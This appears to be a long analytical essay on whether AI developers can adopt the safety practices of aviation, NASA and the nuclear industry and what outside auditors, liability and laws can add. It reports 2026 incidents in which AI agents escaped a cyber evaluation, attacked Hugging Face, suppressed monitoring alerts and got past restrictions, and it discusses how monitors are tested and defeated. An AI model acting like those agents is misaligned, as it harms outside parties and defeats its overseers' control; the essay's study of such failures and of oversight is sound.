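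Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's call for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Robinson also said that before these companies build much more capable systems, they need new science that can ensure a model makes safe choices when nobody is looking.

Robinson's comparison with aviation is less simple than it sounds, because airliners became safe partly through trial and error. An AI company can immediately copy aviation's habits of reporting and investigation, but not the decades of service with a stable design, which matter most on Downer's account. Robinson's request for new science suggests that he sees this too.

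The complaint dates back to at least May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. He said that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Anthropic has faced it too. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the company with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems.

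Resignations are weak evidence about an organisation, because contented staff have no reason to write essays about leaving. Some readers also asked how much money Robinson had made from his shares before he developed moral objections. The answer affects how much one admires him, but not whether he is right. OpenAI's chronology supports his description of a company that fixes things after they break. Hubinger's statement is in some ways better evidence, because he was still working for the company he was criticising when he made it.

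Outsiders know less about another dispute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers around the beginning of October for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, replied that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret, but that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but if the remaining staff can't tell what their colleagues did wrong, some will probably share less, including warnings that others should hear.

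### Do AI companies drift as NASA did?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters now operate together at AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They wrote with the Hugging Face incident in mind but mention it only briefly. OpenAI's chronology supports some of the four parts of their argument more strongly than others.

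Structural secrecy fits best. A team knew about the message board in May and other staff knew in June, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about it. False assurance is also plausible, since agents had exchanged messages for weeks without visible harm, though OpenAI does not report that anyone reasoned this way. The evidence of production pressure is weaker. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its network, which could reflect haste or confidence in the repair.

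The AI industry has never had much independent oversight, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call its governance "embryonic", so erosion of oversight is an odd description. Their better point is that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so outsiders' expertise falls further behind with each year of progress.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that their three historical cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because all three did. Their remedies are more useful than their prediction. They recommend that companies let a safety group halt a release without the consent of managers who are under pressure to ship, and that companies answer every safety objection in writing. At NASA, the second rule would have required a reply to the Marshall engineers' memos about the booster joint. Before a release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong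 and work out which series of decisions caused the failure. Each new generation of models should also need fresh evidence of safety, since the record of earlier models is a precedent but doesn't prove that the new ones are safe.

Most of these remedies concern deployment, and a company could have adopted all of them without preventing the July attack. OpenAI never meant to deploy the model that did most of the damage, and the attack took place during a test intended to make models safer. The remedies would also have to apply to training and internal testing.

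Kroll and colleagues argue that the existing science of safety applies to AI, despite its novelty. They criticise the industry for treating safety as a property of a model that a benchmark can measure, when it depends on how models, people and procedures interact. OpenAI, for example, attributes the July attack to a combination of tasks that the agents could not solve, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Testing a single agent would not have revealed the effect these messages could have. Kroll and colleagues found that "no bad news" cultures and constant rushing are common in information technology. They recommend senior positions for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything.

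They also reject the idea that future AI might destroy humanity, and think it distracts from systems that already exist. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that everyone's lives are at stake, yet it makes a similar complaint, contrasting AI companies with American air traffic control. Controllers handle over 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year, and reports on single accidents run to nearly two hundred pages. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because air traffic control is a mature system that its designers deliberately kept loosely coupled. But both groups want AI companies to behave more like other hazardous industries, even though they disagree about the size of the danger, so the case for doing so does not depend on the most alarming forecasts.

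### What the companies changed

OpenAI replied to Robinson that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". There is evidence that it does. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. In August it suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic describes similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned staff.

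OpenAI's response to a smaller incident in September is more informative. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools. In May, by contrast, work had continued after a team saw agents using the internet without permission. The Associated Press linked the September pause to the probing of government websites instead, so the chatbot may not have been the only reason. Even so, OpenAI seems to have responded to a fairly small warning much as it should have in May.

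OpenAI also gave up a product after finding a fault before launch. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. NASA's managers, by contrast, signed waivers for the Shuttle even though they knew that gas was burning its O-rings.

The Navy's experience suggests that this may not last. About twenty years after the loss of Thresher, SUBSAFE's staff became complacent. OpenAI made these decisions within about ten weeks of a public humiliation. A better test will be whether it makes similar decisions when nothing has gone wrong for a year and a rival has just released a stronger model.

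OpenAI's new rules for alarms would partly remain in effect after the fear fades. Its software now examines AI agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's readiness reviews were meant to do. OpenAI is also working on systems that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

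OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is probably true, but the incident is a weak test of the monitoring because OpenAI studied it before improving its detection. A fair test would use incidents that the system's designers had never seen.

False alarms could also undo the rule. Suppose the software watches a million runs a week and wrongly sends a serious alert for one in 100,000. Staff would get ten false alerts a week, or 520 a year. With two real incidents a year, that would be 260 false alerts for every real incident. OpenAI's responders could grow used to them, as American pilots did to false terrain warnings.

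The companies also argue that slowing down has its own dangers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The need for defences would justify almost any speed unless someone specifies how much defence is enough, and a developer that wants to train its next model is badly placed to judge that.

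### Can anyone specify what a general agent should do?

Most of the changes so far concern how a company watches and stops its agents. It is less clear whether engineers can make the agents themselves reliable with the methods that work for aircraft. In 2021 Achiam, who was working at OpenAI, wrote that AI would "get there" if it adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He said that people worried about AI catastrophe had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. A year later he proposed a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out the required behaviour and acceptable error for each area of use.

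*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) is a reply from one of the people Achiam had criticised. Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He previously spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He does not claim to be an expert on reliability, but he watched that work closely.

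Byrnes's colleagues could say exactly what each part was for. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated noise limit and under stated conditions. They also had models that predicted the sensor's behaviour from its components, and tests to check the predictions. Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AGI would be valuable largely because it did things its makers could not describe in advance, so they could not write a specification for it.

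Byrnes thinks companies still need rigour. The solar probe had to work the first time, in conditions that nobody could reproduce on Earth, and his colleagues succeeded because they understood it thoroughly. He thinks AGI will be similar, because developers can test it safely only up to a point and will get no second attempt if they fail the first time such systems could seize lasting power. He therefore considers good engineering practice the minimum that could give people a chance, even though nobody knows how to apply it to AGI. He suspects that a specification would have to describe a system's motives rather than its actions. He reads Achiam's complaint as an indictment of OpenAI and its competitors for racing to build AGI without the kind of understanding his colleagues had of the probe.

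His argument bears directly on iterative deployment, a form of trial and error that works as long as people can survive every error. If a company increases a system's abilities gradually and fixes what goes wrong, each step might seem too small to be dangerous. Byrnes compares this with testing whether a nuclear weapon could ignite the atmosphere by setting off a tenth of the planned yield, then two tenths, and so on. The early tests are safe and reveal little about the last one.

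### Narrower tasks and forbidden outcomes

One reader replied to Byrnes in the comments, pointing out that developers already write long specifications for today's models, on topics such as requests for medical advice or bioweapons, and that these grow as the models improve. The reader thought this practice explains why Achiam's view seems natural to people inside the companies, even if it would fail for AGI.

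Another reader proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as making a language model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time in one application, just as safer cars help even though car makers don't solve every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replied that this is like designing a car to go at walking pace on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. In the terms used here, the model would be reliable but not robust.

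The narrow target is also less impressive for agents that work for a long time. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the steps fail independently, an agent completes 1,000 steps without a failure about 90% of the time, but 10,000 steps only about 37%. A reader who had worked on large cloud systems warned that beyond about 99.9%, each further improvement costs far more than the one before. It also leaves less room for new features and quick changes, which AI companies compete on.

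A different reply comes from Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. One reader argued that engineers can specify the outcomes they want to avoid, and the states in which those outcomes become possible, without specifying everything a system does. If lightning must never hit a machine, for instance, engineers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this, arguing that a clever system that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If it obeys the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that either. This is a good objection to relying on the agent's obedience, but a weaker one to having people and separate software watch for dangerous states.

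The dangerous state in the July attack was easy to specify: an agent in a cyber evaluation with unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI had a rule against this, and its staff saw it happen in May, well before the harm. They also needed a rule that work stops when an agent enters a forbidden state and does not restart until someone has explained how it got there. Following that rule would not have required them to understand the agent's motives or predict its plans. Achiam's ordinary engineering practice would therefore have helped a great deal in 2026, although it would help less with agents that can hide what they are doing.

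Another suggestion was to treat a data centre full of AI systems the way engineers treat unreliable parts. If 99.9% of the systems behave well, they could catch the rest. But copies of one model probably share many of their faults, which would weaken this kind of redundancy. Unlike spare parts, the agents in July also influenced each other, and by METR's count about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack.

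### Slow feedback and old habits

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, made an early case for applying high-reliability research to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He noted that a human organisation deploys every AI system. In high-risk uses, he argued, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, because even a dependable model can cause a catastrophe if people use it carelessly. He was writing mainly about organisations that use AI. The incidents of 2026 suggest that his requirement should also apply to the developer's own test environment, where agents did serious harm before any customer was involved.

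In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Raymond Arnold is more doubtful that the habits will transfer. Unlike a deck crew, the people who train a new model may not learn of a mistake for months, or may learn only when it is too late. The table of delays supports him, since Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach at least three months after it happened. But a developer can shorten some of these delays by searching old records for incidents nobody noticed at the time, as OpenAI did when it reviewed millions of past agent runs, and by planting harmless test incidents to see how quickly staff respond.

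Arnold also worries about how hard it is to change a company's habits. The hospital programme in his notes took nine years to reach its reported result. OpenAI wrote new rules for alarms in about five weeks, but its responders will need far longer to get used to stopping a run at three in the morning without worrying about what their managers will think. Most developers replace their leading models several times a year, so they would have to learn these habits while the systems they watch keep changing.

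## What can outside institutions add?

A company that has to learn new habits while its products keep changing may not notice when those habits slip, but an outsider might. Other hazardous industries use accident investigators, confidential reporting schemes, inspections by other operators, licences, and liability backed by insurance. AI developers now face early versions of some of these, but many are voluntary or have not yet taken effect.

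### Accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Boeing's door-plug blowout, examines civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airline. The Board can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or order a change. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends remedies, and the FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers can't use the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.

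The Board has only a few hundred staff, so it borrows experts from the manufacturer, the airline and the unions. They know the aircraft best, but they have an interest in what the investigation finds. In 1991 and 1994 two Boeing 737s suddenly rolled over and crashed, killing 157 people. Boeing suggested that a pilot in the second crash might have pressed the wrong rudder pedal. In 1996 a third 737 had a similar problem but landed safely, and its crew could describe what had happened. The Board concluded in 1999 that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command, and the FAA later required a new design. If Boeing had run the investigation, it might well have concluded that the pilot was at fault.

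The Board says more than four in five of its recommendations are eventually adopted, but that figure counts easy recommendations the same as hard ones. Around 1970 it began asking for equipment that would automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress did not require the equipment until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

The closest AI counterpart is METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited the investigation and chose its dates. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers at first had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong,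 overconfident or missing key details. Air crash investigators also depend on machines, but they use flight recorders to collect evidence rather than interpret it.

### Near-miss reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

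The FAA started a scheme for reporting such incidents in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over licences, has received the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts may telephone the person who sent a report, but they remove the name and other identifying details before adding the report to a database that anyone can search.

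The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless they describe a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve incompetence, and the person has a clean record for the previous five years.

People now send about 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that they trust the scheme. It is much harder to show how many accidents the reports have prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often something happens. NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard but can't make either of them fix it.

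AI laws send reports to a different kind of recipient. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They must do so within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Only the attorney general can bring a civil case under the law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This arrangement is reasonable for incidents that cause serious harm, and NASA's scheme doesn't protect reports of those either. But few companies will voluntarily report near misses to an official who can sue them.

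The law's definitions could also leave out useful warnings. One kind of incident it covers is a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight "outside a controlled test". OpenAI's agents broke out during a test in July, and lawyers could dispute whether the test was still controlled at that point.

Illinois will also require large developers to set up anonymous channels for staff to report concerns, but these channels are internal, as United's warning to its own pilots was. A neutral body that collected near misses from every developer might have warned OpenAI before the July attack, provided that Anthropic had noticed its April breach by then.

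### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operated a nuclear power station joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks watching how a plant's operators work. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the chief executives of the other companies who did well and who did badly. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The public does not see the reports, so staff can speak more openly.

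The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against every nuclear company. Suppose 50 companies own reactors, and an accident at any one would cost each of them $1 billion in forced shutdowns. A company that lowers its yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves itself an average of $1 million a year and saves the other 49 companies $49 million. Left alone, it will spend too little on safety, so the others have good reason to inspect it. The industry used this kind of inspection to deal with companies that benefit from a careful operator's spending without contributing to it.

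If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the law also requires the owners of all large American reactors to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

The industry's record improved after 1979. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement.

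Two plants show what INPO could and could not do. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owning company's directors that its management had failed, and the top executives left. Pressure from peers seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. At Davis-Besse, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from both INPO and the Commission had missed the damage.

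AI developers have nothing like INPO. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but testing a model is different from watching how a company works. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to INPO's work. Several developers gave METR access to their best internal models and to information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one, and the companies approved which confidential facts it could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a model. But no insurer uses the findings to set a premium, and no company has to pay for a rival's accident.

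### Licensing

A licence is the strongest outside check, because the company may not sell or run the product until someone else has approved it. The best-known success involved thalidomide, a sedative that was popular in West Germany when a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but officials confirmed only 17 cases in the United States, where patients had received it in trials or from abroad.

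A licensing agency is another reviewer in series, so it also blocks or delays some good products. American regulators did not approve a beta blocker for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun prescribing them for it. Some patients probably died because of the delay, but nobody can identify them as they could the children harmed by thalidomide. Agencies may therefore become too cautious. They may also rely too much on the applicant, as the FAA did when it let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

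The applicant and the agency must also know what a test result proves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, particularly when several agents interact. A licence based on today's tests would therefore offer much less assurance than one for an airliner.

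No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most powerful models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A licence for releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

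### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has done to others, but a court can take only what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $500 million a year, so they have a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as they should.

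Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly bill that managers notice. Since the 1860s, steam boiler insurers have inspected boilers and refused to cover dangerous ones. This works if the insurer can tell a safe boiler from a dangerous one and has seen enough explosions to set a price. Neither is true yet for advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. It also recommends that governments buy only from developers with explicit cover, which would give insurers a reason to learn how to inspect those developers.

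The most important liability case so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

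The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Bonta has mentioned 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the state's other demands matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

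The suit also shows how liability can discourage openness. Bonta supports his case partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Companies could therefore give prosecutors less to quote by publishing less. Air crash investigation avoids some of this problem because the Board's conclusions can't be used in damages cases, though injured people can still sue on other evidence.

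### AI laws in force and still to come

At the end of November 2026, most of the rules for frontier developers had not started to apply or carried no penalty.

| Arrangement | Status | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
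| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Ban on false safety statements from January 2027, most other duties from January 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $3 million per violation |
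| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers, but they are too new to have a record. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means.

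Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Its law covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train very large AI models. Each year, auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, send a report to the state and publish a redacted summary. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. The maximum penalty is small, at 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Developers will have replaced today's models well before the first audit.

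Two bills introduced in California in 2025 offer other designs. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. That protection could encourage developers to seek certification, but the certifiers might compete for their business by being lenient. AB 1405 would have taken the modest step of creating a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct.

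The White House accord is a one-page statement with no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It says that turning its steps into law may make sense later (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The two companies have carried this out differently.

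Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

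METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check the reasoning.

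OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while they are being trained, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

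These are useful questions, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. OpenAI itself says that METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed, and Transluce can use only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved, as Mother Jones reports. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of the pledge. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes what seems the fairest view, that the evaluators are credible and their work is valuable, but the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

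The restriction on conversations may matter most. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. NASA's reporting scheme, by contrast, works because a pilot's employer need not find out who sent the report. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in early October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. But one of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear could keep warnings from evaluators even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

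### Do outsiders know enough?

Opponents of mandatory audits say that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge these companies and that the rules will slow useful work. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that an Illinois bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits.

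Auditors with the necessary skills are scarce. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and contrasts them with the teams of examiners inside large banks. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but they admit that the top two are not yet feasible.

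But small teams have already found things that the companies missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. An auditor who knows little about AI could still ask what staff did about each alarm and who had the authority to stop the run. Those questions might have brought the May warnings to the attention of OpenAI's leaders in June 2026.

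The complaint about cost is weaker for the Illinois law. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, calls the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the law requires audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers. The audits are also annual and don't hold up launches. Delay would be a serious problem if developers had to wait for approval before each release.

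### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Critics of self-certification worry that a company under pressure from rivals will judge its own work too kindly. An outside auditor can also be too lenient because of *capture*, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the public companies they audited, and created a body to inspect those auditors.

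Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture carries a similar risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

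The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, factories in one group chose and paid their own auditors as usual. In the other group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, and the experiment changed several things at once. Still, it suggests that AI auditors would be more honest if developers did not choose them.

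Governments can also be captured by the companies they regulate. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence of independence, but its legislators will be tempted to favor these companies each time they vote on a rule that affects them.

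### Can rivals keep a shared standard?

INPO's members had less to lose by sharing information than AI developers do. In the 1980s most American utilities were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so a plant manager could explain a good procedure to another company without losing a customer. Airlines compete and still share safety data, but a report about a false terrain warning doesn't help a rival build a better aircraft. Information about how an AI model was trained can be important for judging its risks and also valuable to competitors. Anthropic's redactions show that rivalry already limits what outsiders can publish.

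A voluntary standard is also fragile. Suppose six companies sign one, and each has a 90% chance of following it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all six follow it is about 53% for one year and about 15% for three years. They probably won't decide independently, since a company that sees a rival break the rules has more reason to break them too.

A law that binds every competitor removes much of this temptation, because a company no longer loses ground by being careful. This may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although companies may also support a fairly mild law to head off a stricter one. But the law will work only if the state notices violations and the penalty exceeds the gain. If breaking a rule let a company release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million, a $3 million fine would not deter it even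 if the state caught it every time.
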